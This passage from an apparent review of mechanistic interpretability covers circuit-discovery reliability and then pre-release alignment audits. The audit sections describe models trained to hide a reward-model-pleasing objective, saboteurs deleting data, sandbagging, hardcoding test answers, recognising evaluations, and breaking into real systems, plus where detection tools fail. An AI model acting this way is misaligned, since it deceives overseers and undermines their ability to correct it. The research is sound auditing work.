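*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this correction to its statistical tests and also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size. Each one beats all 100. For a catalogue of 5,000 tests, 100 random circuits might be too few. A circuit that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099, so none would pass the correction unless at least 991 of the 5,000 did equally well. With 1,000 random circuits per test, it would be enough for 100 circuits to beat all of theirs.

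Random circuits are also a weak baseline, because a search that picks the best of thousands of edges should outperform them on the prompts it used, even if it has found nothing general. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore divides each set of 1,500 prompts into 1,050 for finding the circuit, 225 for choosing the threshold and 225 for the final test. It chooses one threshold per model on a mixed set of words and uses it for every kind of word, so the threshold cannot be tuned to produce a difference between kinds.

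A second test on fresh prompts would remove most chance findings. In the example with 1,000 entries, 5% of the 200 false ones and 80% of the 800 correct ones would pass again. That would leave 10 false entries among 650, or about 1.5%, but 160 correct entries would fail. Entries that fail could stay in the catalogue, marked as unconfirmed.

Fresh prompts built the same way would not catch an error that affects every run. If all the corrupted prompts change the sentence's length as well as its meaning, the search may find the parts of the model that respond to length, and it will find them again in the second test. An independently written set of prompts, or a different corruption, would be more likely to expose the mistake. One faulty template could also produce a false entry for the same behaviour in all 50 models, and the agreement among those entries would look like evidence that the models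 share a mechanism.

Readers can judge the risk only if the catalogue reports how many tests were run, including those that found nothing. Each entry for a circuit should also give the ablation used, how many times the search was repeated and how closely the results agreed, the result on held-out prompts, and the scores of the random circuits. An entry for a learned feature should give how often the feature reappears across seeds and the label score on a random network.

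## Whether one behaviour has one circuit

A catalogue with one entry per behaviour assumes that each behaviour has a single circuit, and that this circuit is specific to the behaviour rather than a part of the model that every task needs. Researchers tested both assumptions in 2026, and neither holds in general.

### Circuits that every task needs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions.

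They scored every part of the model separately on 1,000 prompts per task, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP. A prompt's circuit was the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit was every part that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then set circuits to zero on other prompts and calculated three quantities:

- Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
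- Necessity is the extra accuracy the model loses when the task's circuit is removed rather than random parts of the same types, as a fraction of its normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the extra accuracy, in percentage points, that a task loses when its own circuit is removed rather than another task's.

If removing the addition circuit lowered performance on addition by 60 points, and removing the other five circuits lowered it by 50 points on average, the specificity gap would be 10 points. The table gives medians for reuse and averages for the other two.

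| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits that EAP-IG finds recur on most prompts, and removing them harms the models' performance. But removing a task's own circuit does almost no more harm than removing another task's. Li and Subramani found a similar result when they replaced activations with averages, with a gap of 1.6 points between the two. RelP's larger gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma models.

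The MLP blocks explain much of this. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 of them, and EAP-IG put all 28 in the addition circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, each prompt's circuit has 24 components, and on every task an average of at least 20 were MLP blocks. Setting most of a model's MLP blocks to zero would ruin performance on almost any task, and once accuracy is as low as it can go, the test can't distinguish one circuit from another. Much smaller circuits partly avoid this problem. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. At 5%, EAP-IG's gap had almost disappeared, except on IOI in the Gemma models.

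Another experiment compared circuits in pairs, removing only the components that one task's circuit had and the other's lacked. For most tasks, removing these components harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit they came from, or more. The exception was addition, where the components exclusive to its circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The choice of discovery method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from how Li and Subramani ran them, since they took RelP's gradients on the corrupted prompts but averaged EAP-IG's over a path between the clean and corrupted prompts. Either way, two catalogue entries could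 look alike because the same program produced them.

### Neurons and features that change with the prompt

Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to their tasks but differ greatly from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, a prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit has 2,242. A catalogue entry that listed only the task circuit would omit about nine in ten of the neurons that EAP-IG selected for a typical prompt.

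Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B with features from public SAEs. The task circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the earlier size, and were just as specific. Average reuse rose only from 9% to 17%, mostly because of addition.

On the IOI task, removing the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead reduced the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, making it more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A catalogue entry built from the recurring features would therefore describe how the model represents the template but not how it selects the name.

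Reuse also fell during the training of OLMo-2-1B. Li and Subramani counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of a task's prompts. By this stricter measure, reuse was 44% to 67% within the first 32 billion tokens, but at most 26% on every task from 399 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage. The early consistency is hard to interpret because the model was near chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions for most of that stage. The early circuits may have reflected general processing that the model applied to every prompt.

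### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a behaviour has only one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they searched for a circuit and then for another that avoided its edges. They used learned masks and set every edge outside the circuit to zero. This is a stricter test than patching in activations from a corrupted prompt, which still contain a lot of ordinary information. They call a circuit that works under these conditions a sheaf.

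The first search rewards the circuit for doing the task, for having few edges, and for being necessary, so that the rest of the model fails without it. The second search has the same goals and adds the penalty

L = (1/|E|) Σ pₑ, summed over the edges e of the first circuit

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and pₑ is the search's current estimate of how likely it is to keep edge e. Every edge the second circuit borrows from the first increases the penalty.

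For IOI in GPT-2, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammatical agreement, Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits that were at least 91% accurate and had Jaccard indices of 0.05 to 0.11. The circuits in each pair overlapped much more in their components than in their edges, so they differed mainly in how those components were connected.

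Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active side by side in normal operation, but one of their own results counts against this. When they removed the first IOI circuit, the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but it chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. An independent second mechanism should have kept accuracy high. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model's other edges are switched off.

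When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty, 11 edges still appeared in all 20 circuits. They stress how few this is compared with the 7,382 edges that appeared at least once. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that three of those 11 edges reached 86.7% by themselves. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues' original IOI study found that this head lowers the score of the name it attends to, so it is surprising that it produces the right answer here. One possible explanation is that the three-edge circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so it attends equally to every token.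 It would then lower the score of the repeated name twice and that of the other name once, leaving the other name with the higher score. The head's attention pattern inside the circuit would show whether this is right. If it is, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, and its accuracy doesn't show that the full model uses the same method.

Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, since removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so the model depends on the group. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80% on the full set of IOI prompts. They found good circuits only after separating the prompts by the order of the names.

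The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning several times on IOI with different random seeds. When the circuits only had to predict the right name, the least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.34. A catalogue could therefore reduce the number of competing circuits by requiring them to match more of the output.

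### Different signals into the same head

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small identifies the answer differently depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name comes first. Starting with "When Mary and John" puts it second without changing the task.

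Their method, ACC++, works out why each head attends where it does. Before normalisation, a head's attention from token d to token s is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where Ω = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors of the two tokens, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, so the head can receive information at token d along each uₖ and at token s along each vₖ. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential candidates until the attention falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates become edges of the circuit. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals. The whole trace takes one forward pass and no corrupted prompts.

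Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their edges and by the directions those edges used. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that followed the wording of the templates.

One important difference in GPT-2 small was in the input to head 9 of layer 9, a name mover in both groups. When the answer was the second of the two names, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that ACC++'s labelling program described as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover used that signal to find the name and copy it. When the answer came first, it relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A catalogue that listed only the heads would miss this difference, because the same name mover appears for both orders.

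mGPT, a multilingual model, showed a similar pattern on IOI prompts in four languages. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, because the same components often carried different signals in different languages.

The descriptions of the signals are less reliable than the groupings. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed an interpretability test. The test only required a language model to accept the description significantly more often for passages with a strong signal than for random ones. Franco and colleagues do not trace what led an MLP block to send a signal, so the circuits can end before the explanation is complete.

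### Different edges with the same function

Circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers built four sets of prompts from words of different frequencies and a fifth that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

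The circuits appeared to specialise by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges of two circuits for words of the same frequency had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for words of different frequencies. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and every model had a similar one. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that Pythia handles rare and common words differently.

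Running each circuit on the other sets of words gave little support for this. In all five models, accuracy was only two to three percentage points higher on the words used to find the circuit than on other words. Circuits from repeated runs on the same set were also interchangeable, although in Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that seemed specialised to one set. They added these edges to those common to all five sets and measured the increase in accuracy.

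| Model | Increase on the same words | Increase on other words | Increase from random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.028 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.010 |

In the largest model, 97% of the benefit carried over to other words. The increases on the same words equal the whole accuracy difference between the common edges and the full circuits, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that edges found for only one set contribute almost nothing. The test may have included edges shared by several sets, which would make the benefit more likely to carry over.

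Counting how many of the five sets each edge appears in gives a more convincing result. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that appeared in all five sets kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four sets recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy, as it did in every other model except the smallest. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit can therefore hide a mechanism that the circuits share. If each search independently had a 10% chance of missing a useful edge, that edge would appear in all 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits only 12% of the time.

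Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another prompt with rarer or more common words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism, because the state may already contain the answer. The swap would work as long as the model stored the answer in the same format for rare and common words, even if it computed the answer differently.

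These tests can detect real specialisation. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests found differences in both edges and function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same result as the copying task.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this made the edges common to all five sets look 85 percentage points more accurate than they were when tested alone. If a catalogue lists edges, its builders should test exactly those edges.

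The copying study is compatible with the results on name order in GPT-2. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked at which components were connected, while Franco and colleagues also looked at the signals those connections carried. The Pythia models could use the same connections for rare and common words but send different signals along them.

### Why several explanations can fit

A small example shows how a model can have more than one correct circuit. Suppose an output appears only if four conditions hold, and each of four heads establishes two of them:

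- head A establishes conditions 1 and 2,
- head B establishes conditions 3 and 4,
- head C establishes conditions 1 and 3,
- head D establishes conditions 2 and 4.

If a model can produce an output using either heads A and B or heads C and D, each pair is a circuit. The two circuits are equally small and perfectly faithful, but they share no heads. Size and faithfulness alone therefore give no reason to choose one over the other. Both would fail a completeness test, because the full model still works after losing either pair. The complete circuit includes all four heads.

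In a 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Méloux's team trained small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated every candidate explanation. The team found several circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal values. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

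The result applies to the criteria used and to networks small enough for a complete search. A stricter criterion could rule some explanations out, as completeness does in the example. The growth with size suggests that larger models have the same problem, but nobody can list every explanation of a language model to check.

Chen and colleagues offer a counting proof for transformers. They treat each head and MLP block as adding a fixed amount to the output on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its components' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. With even more circuits, two that have nearly the same effect must also have little overlap.

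The proof depends on strong assumptions. It treats effects as fixed amounts that add up, which is reasonable for small changes, but isolating these circuits means removing most of the model. The counting argument also shows only that two circuits behave like each other. To conclude that both behave like the full model, Chen and colleagues must assume that removing parts barely changes the model's outputs.

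The guarantee also weakens as the test set grows. GPT-2 small's 156 components form about 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. If a tester sorted the output on each prompt into just ten ranges, 47 prompts would allow 10⁴⁷ combinations of results, and the counting argument would no longer guarantee that two circuits match, though two still might. A large and varied set of prompts is therefore a practical way to rule out some alternative circuits.

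### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Even if a behaviour has a single smallest circuit, finding it can be impractical. In the example with four heads, the task is to choose the fewest heads that together establish every condition. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most experts believe none exists. One could build such a network for any set cover problem, so a program that always found the smallest circuit would also solve set cover. Trying every combination is infeasible, since even 100 heads have about 10³⁰ subsets.

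This argument concerns the worst case, and trained models may be much easier to search than networks built to be difficult. A catalogue also may not need the smallest circuit. For set cover with 1,000 conditions, a simple program that repeatedly picks the head establishing the most remaining conditions uses at most about 7.5 times the minimum number of heads. Circuit searches have no such guarantee, but testing whether a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour takes only one forward pass per prompt.

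In the copying study, ACDC's circuits kept most of the larger models' accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits left the model with at most one right answer in 225. A heuristic search can therefore find a circuit that works and that the model depends on, but it cannot prove that the circuit is the smallest or the only one.

### What an entry should hold

It would make sense for a catalogue to have one entry per function and to list the known implementations under it. Recording only one circuit would be too narrow, because another search may return different edges that work just as well. Listing the alternatives without grouping them would make the model look more fragmented than it is, since many may be versions of one mechanism.

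Besides the usual details of how each implementation was found and tested, the entry should give

- how many searches selected each edge,
- how well each implementation works on the prompts used to find the others,
- what happens to the rest of the model when the implementation is removed,
- how much its removal harms unrelated tasks.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the entry could list the name mover once and separately describe the signals it receives for each order of the names. It would list Chen and colleagues' two circuits as subgraphs that can each do the task in isolation, and note that nobody has shown the full model runs both. If someone later showed that the two circuits' internal values were interchangeable, the catalogue could merge them.

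Parts that every task needs could have a single entry for the whole model. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that all six task circuits identified by EAP-IG shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads is mostly an attention sink. Another attends to the digits in addition problems, the true and false values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI, so it seems to collect whatever information the task requires. A single entry for this head would keep readers from mistaking it for one that only does addition or only finds names.

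## Whether a catalogue could inform audits before release

Before releasing a model, a company may want an alignment audit, which checks whether the model has a goal or habit that nobody intended. Auditors mostly study the model's behaviour by sending it prompts and reading its answers. With a catalogue of mechanisms, they could also see how the model differs internally from an earlier one.

### How such an audit would work

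An audit that used a catalogue might go as follows:

1. The auditor gets the new model's weights, or the developer runs the software for the auditor.
2. A pipeline repeats the catalogue's stored experiments on the new model and translates its activations into features that already have labels.
3. A program compares the results with the entries for a reference model, ideally an earlier one from the same family.
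4. The program flags differences, such as a feature with no counterpart or a circuit whose removal no longer harms its task.
5. People investigate each flag and test whether the difference leads to bad behaviour.

Suppose an entry lists four attention heads that make the reference model refuse harmful requests. The pipeline removes the corresponding heads from the new model, but the new model still refuses. Refusal may have moved to other heads, backup heads may have taken over, or the pipeline may have matched the wrong heads. None of these is necessarily dangerous, so a flagged difference is only a reason to look further. Repeated searches on one model often disagree, so the pipeline would also have to run several times on the reference model and flag only differences larger than those between runs.

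Comparing a new model with a reference model can't reveal a problem that both share. For example, if both flatter their users, the comparison won't detect the flattery.

To rely on the results, an auditor would need to know how often the method detects a real problem, how often it raises a false alarm, how long it takes and what access it requires. Suppose a pipeline compares 2,000 mechanisms, five of which have changed in a way that matters. If it flags 80% of those five and 2% of the rest, it will miss one real problem, and people will have to investigate the other four along with about 40 false alarms. That would take almost 100 hours at 2.2 hours each, the average time reviewers took to check an agent's project in the MechEvalAgent study.

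Nobody knows these rates for a real model, because nobody has a full list of its problems. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) names this as one of two main difficulties with audits, along with how much of researchers' time they take. The usual solution is to plant a problem in a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it.

### A model with a hidden objective

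*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, organised at Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

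Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was made. The table gives the researcher-hours each team spent before finding the fictional errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilling | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilling, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
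| 4 | Prompts and answers only | No discovery | More than 70 |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, which can lead it to continue with something it would otherwise withhold. Team 3 started replies with a supposedly private reminder about what the model should not mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study, so the team knew what to search for.

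The game is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. One researcher on Team 1 inspected the SAE features that were active on a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found the right one in 90 minutes. But Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a search by meaning, using a small open model, and one of the fictional documents came 20th in the results. Only one document in 10,000 was fictional, so the search had almost solved the game without using the audited model. The SAE feature may just have responded to text about AI behaviour.

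SAEs did better than search on other inputs. When the input was a conversation in which the model exploited an error, search usually failed to find the fictional documents, but a relevant SAE feature was often among the most active. Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Of a million features, 83 were active there in more than 90% of conversations, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. An auditor could easily read 83 labels. However, the researchers ran these comparisons after the game, when they already knew the answer.

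Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights. Team 3 had the weights but used the model only through prompts and answers. Interpreting the SAE features also depended on the data, since people worked out what a feature meant by reading the training texts that activated it. The SAEs had also been trained on text that included the fictional documents. A public SAE trained on general text might have no feature for these errors, and a catalogue built from it would then have missed the objective.

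The game included no harmless model, so it gives no false-alarm rate. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model and its data with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so people outside Anthropic can now test their tools on this problem.

### Testing the audit of a real developer

Anthropic also tested a light version of the audit it runs on its own models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide the sabotage. Two harmless versions served as controls. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios, and one researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

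The researcher identified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but they barely affected averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. A catalogue that reduced a model to a few summary scores could lose evidence in the same way.

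Five models are too few to establish an error rate. If the audit caught only 37% of saboteurs, it would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. To show with the same confidence that an audit catches at least 95% of saboteurs, testers would need it to catch 59 in a row.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the saboteurs were also easy targets because they sometimes stated their intentions outright. The UK AI Security Institute tried something harder. In its game, one team made models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on a test, and another team tried ten methods of detecting them. Neither prompting nor simple methods based on the models' internals could reliably distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability. Training the sandbagging models further on the task restored their full performance,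 but such training also improved some honest models, so it could cause false alarms.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger set of targets, consisting of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on documents describing it. They combined each of these with two methods of teaching the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions.

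An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. Each set included ordinary chat and usually one extra tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for several set-ups across all 56 models.

| Tools | Success rate |
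|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, with transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, with steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, with prefilling by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, with user messages generated by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, with completion of plain text by the target | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools work on text alone. In each, a second language model writes many varied inputs, and the agent reads what the target produces. When the agent had to write those inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

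Five tools used the target's internals: two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Among models with the weaker training against confession, these tools on average raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. They lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the two groups with the stronger training. Averaged over the four groups, the benefit was close to zero.

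The SAE result is the most relevant to a catalogue. The tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the releases on Neuronpedia, so this was close to a trial of a public catalogue in an audit. The tool gave little benefit for any group of models, though it did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On the model that learned this behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat and eight with the SAE, but in 15 with the best text-based tools.

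Sometimes the SAE revealed the right clue but the agent didn't use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. An agent running on one of the best models of late 2026 might well use the same features better.

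The benchmark does not measure false alarms, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every target had something to find. The behaviours it tested also came from narrow training, which tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. A problem that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find with white-box tools.

### Comparing models without knowing what to look for

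Each auditor in the games had one suspicious model to investigate. The route described above also needs a way to screen a new model against an old one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, comes closest to this for open models.

The method uses a crosscoder, the kind of shared dictionary that followed features through training in the checkpoint studies above. Ordinary crosscoders work less well for finding differences between models. A shared feature helps to rebuild both models' activations, so training favours shared features over ones that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into three parts: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Training mainly minimises

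‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

where x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on the same text. The program builds x̂_A from the A-only and shared features, and x̂_B from the B-only and shared ones. An A-only feature can't help to rebuild model B, so there is no pressure on it to become shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further to reason. Each comparison used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The table lists the main features and what happened when the researchers changed each feature's strength.

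| Feature | Model | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B; a similar one in DeepSeek's model | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship, for example about Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Assertions of American superiority | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly invented |
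| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS-20B | Answers that introduce the model as ChatGPT | Not reported |

They tested whether the shared features aligned the two models by taking a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and translating it through those features into Qwen's activations, where it had a similar effect. To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map between the models, used it to move the feature across, and strengthened the feature in both. Claude then rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the main features scored 5, but this isn't conclusive because a poor linear map could produce the same score. Steering on 30 prompts gave more direct evidence. The political features strongly changed their own model's answers but had little effect on the other model's.

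A high score doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but it seems to have no single direction that acts as this one does in Qwen.

The screening was less reliable than the steering. In five training runs with different seeds or dictionary divisions, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs. Most of the features in the exclusive parts of the dictionary did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Five percent of the full dictionary's 131,072 features is about 6,500, and checking them all at five minutes each would take some 550 hours. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic labels to narrow them down, and recommend the method only as a first screen before other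 tests.

None of these features exposed a hidden problem. Anyone who asked Qwen about Tiananmen Square would notice the censorship, and Jiralerspong and Bricken were already looking for political features because of earlier research. The copyright feature is better evidence that screening can find things nobody thought to ask about, because they had not expected it. But OpenAI presumably intended the model to refuse such requests. A more convincing test would be to plant a behaviour in one of two models, then count how often screening finds it and how many irrelevant features an auditor has to read first.

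The method also has trouble comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, which might be the comparison an auditor needs most often. In preliminary experiments, the crosscoder tended to learn "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature in both exclusive parts. Comparing checkpoints with an ordinary crosscoder might work better for a model that has only had further training.

### How laboratories use internals

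Developers already examine models' internals before release, but mostly to answer a specific question. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) use this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to argue that partial understanding can be enough. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

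Steering of this kind can itself produce misleading results. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. Some of the 8% could also have been a side effect of the steering, and Nanda and colleagues call ruling this out a core difficulty for such work.

Anthropic's researchers also compared Sonnet 4.5's internals at different stages of training to see how its awareness of being tested had developed. This is close to using a catalogue, with earlier versions of the same model as the reference. It shows that such a comparison can be practical for a developer that keeps its checkpoints.

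In the same post, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose problems relevant to safety, try simple methods first and judge progress by measurable tasks. They regret spending much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, because they could not tell how useful a given improvement was. When they tried SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar text, the results were mostly disappointing. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

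Anthropic's team made a similar change. It used to focus on breaking models down fully into interpretable parts, but now gives priority to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to its system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

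Investigating incidents is another priority. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. A search like this can establish what the models did, but Lindsey argues that finding out what led a model to do it often requires looking at its internals.

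Neither team's new priorities require a general catalogue. A researcher who wants to know why a model broke into a particular system can start from the transcript of the incident and trace only the features relevant to it.

### The case for systematic mapping

The main argument for continuing to map mechanisms is that targeted methods depend on someone suspecting a problem. Nanda and colleagues concede that SAEs are useful for finding problems no one suspected, and the copyright feature is a small example. A catalogue could also save time after an incident by giving investigators features that already have labels and known effects.

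Text-based tools may also become less effective. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether prefilling will keep working if models get better at keeping secrets, and Lindsey is concerned that written reasoning may become less informative. A model could learn to give careful answers under any prompt while the mechanism behind the problem remains, and then only its internals would reveal the problem. However, AuditBench casts some doubt on this argument, because white-box tools lost their advantage on the models with the strongest training against confession, where they should have been most useful.

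Some critics think it is a mistake to judge interpretability by its immediate results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods judged this way survive because they beat simple baselines, whether or not they explain anything. One comment on the Google DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

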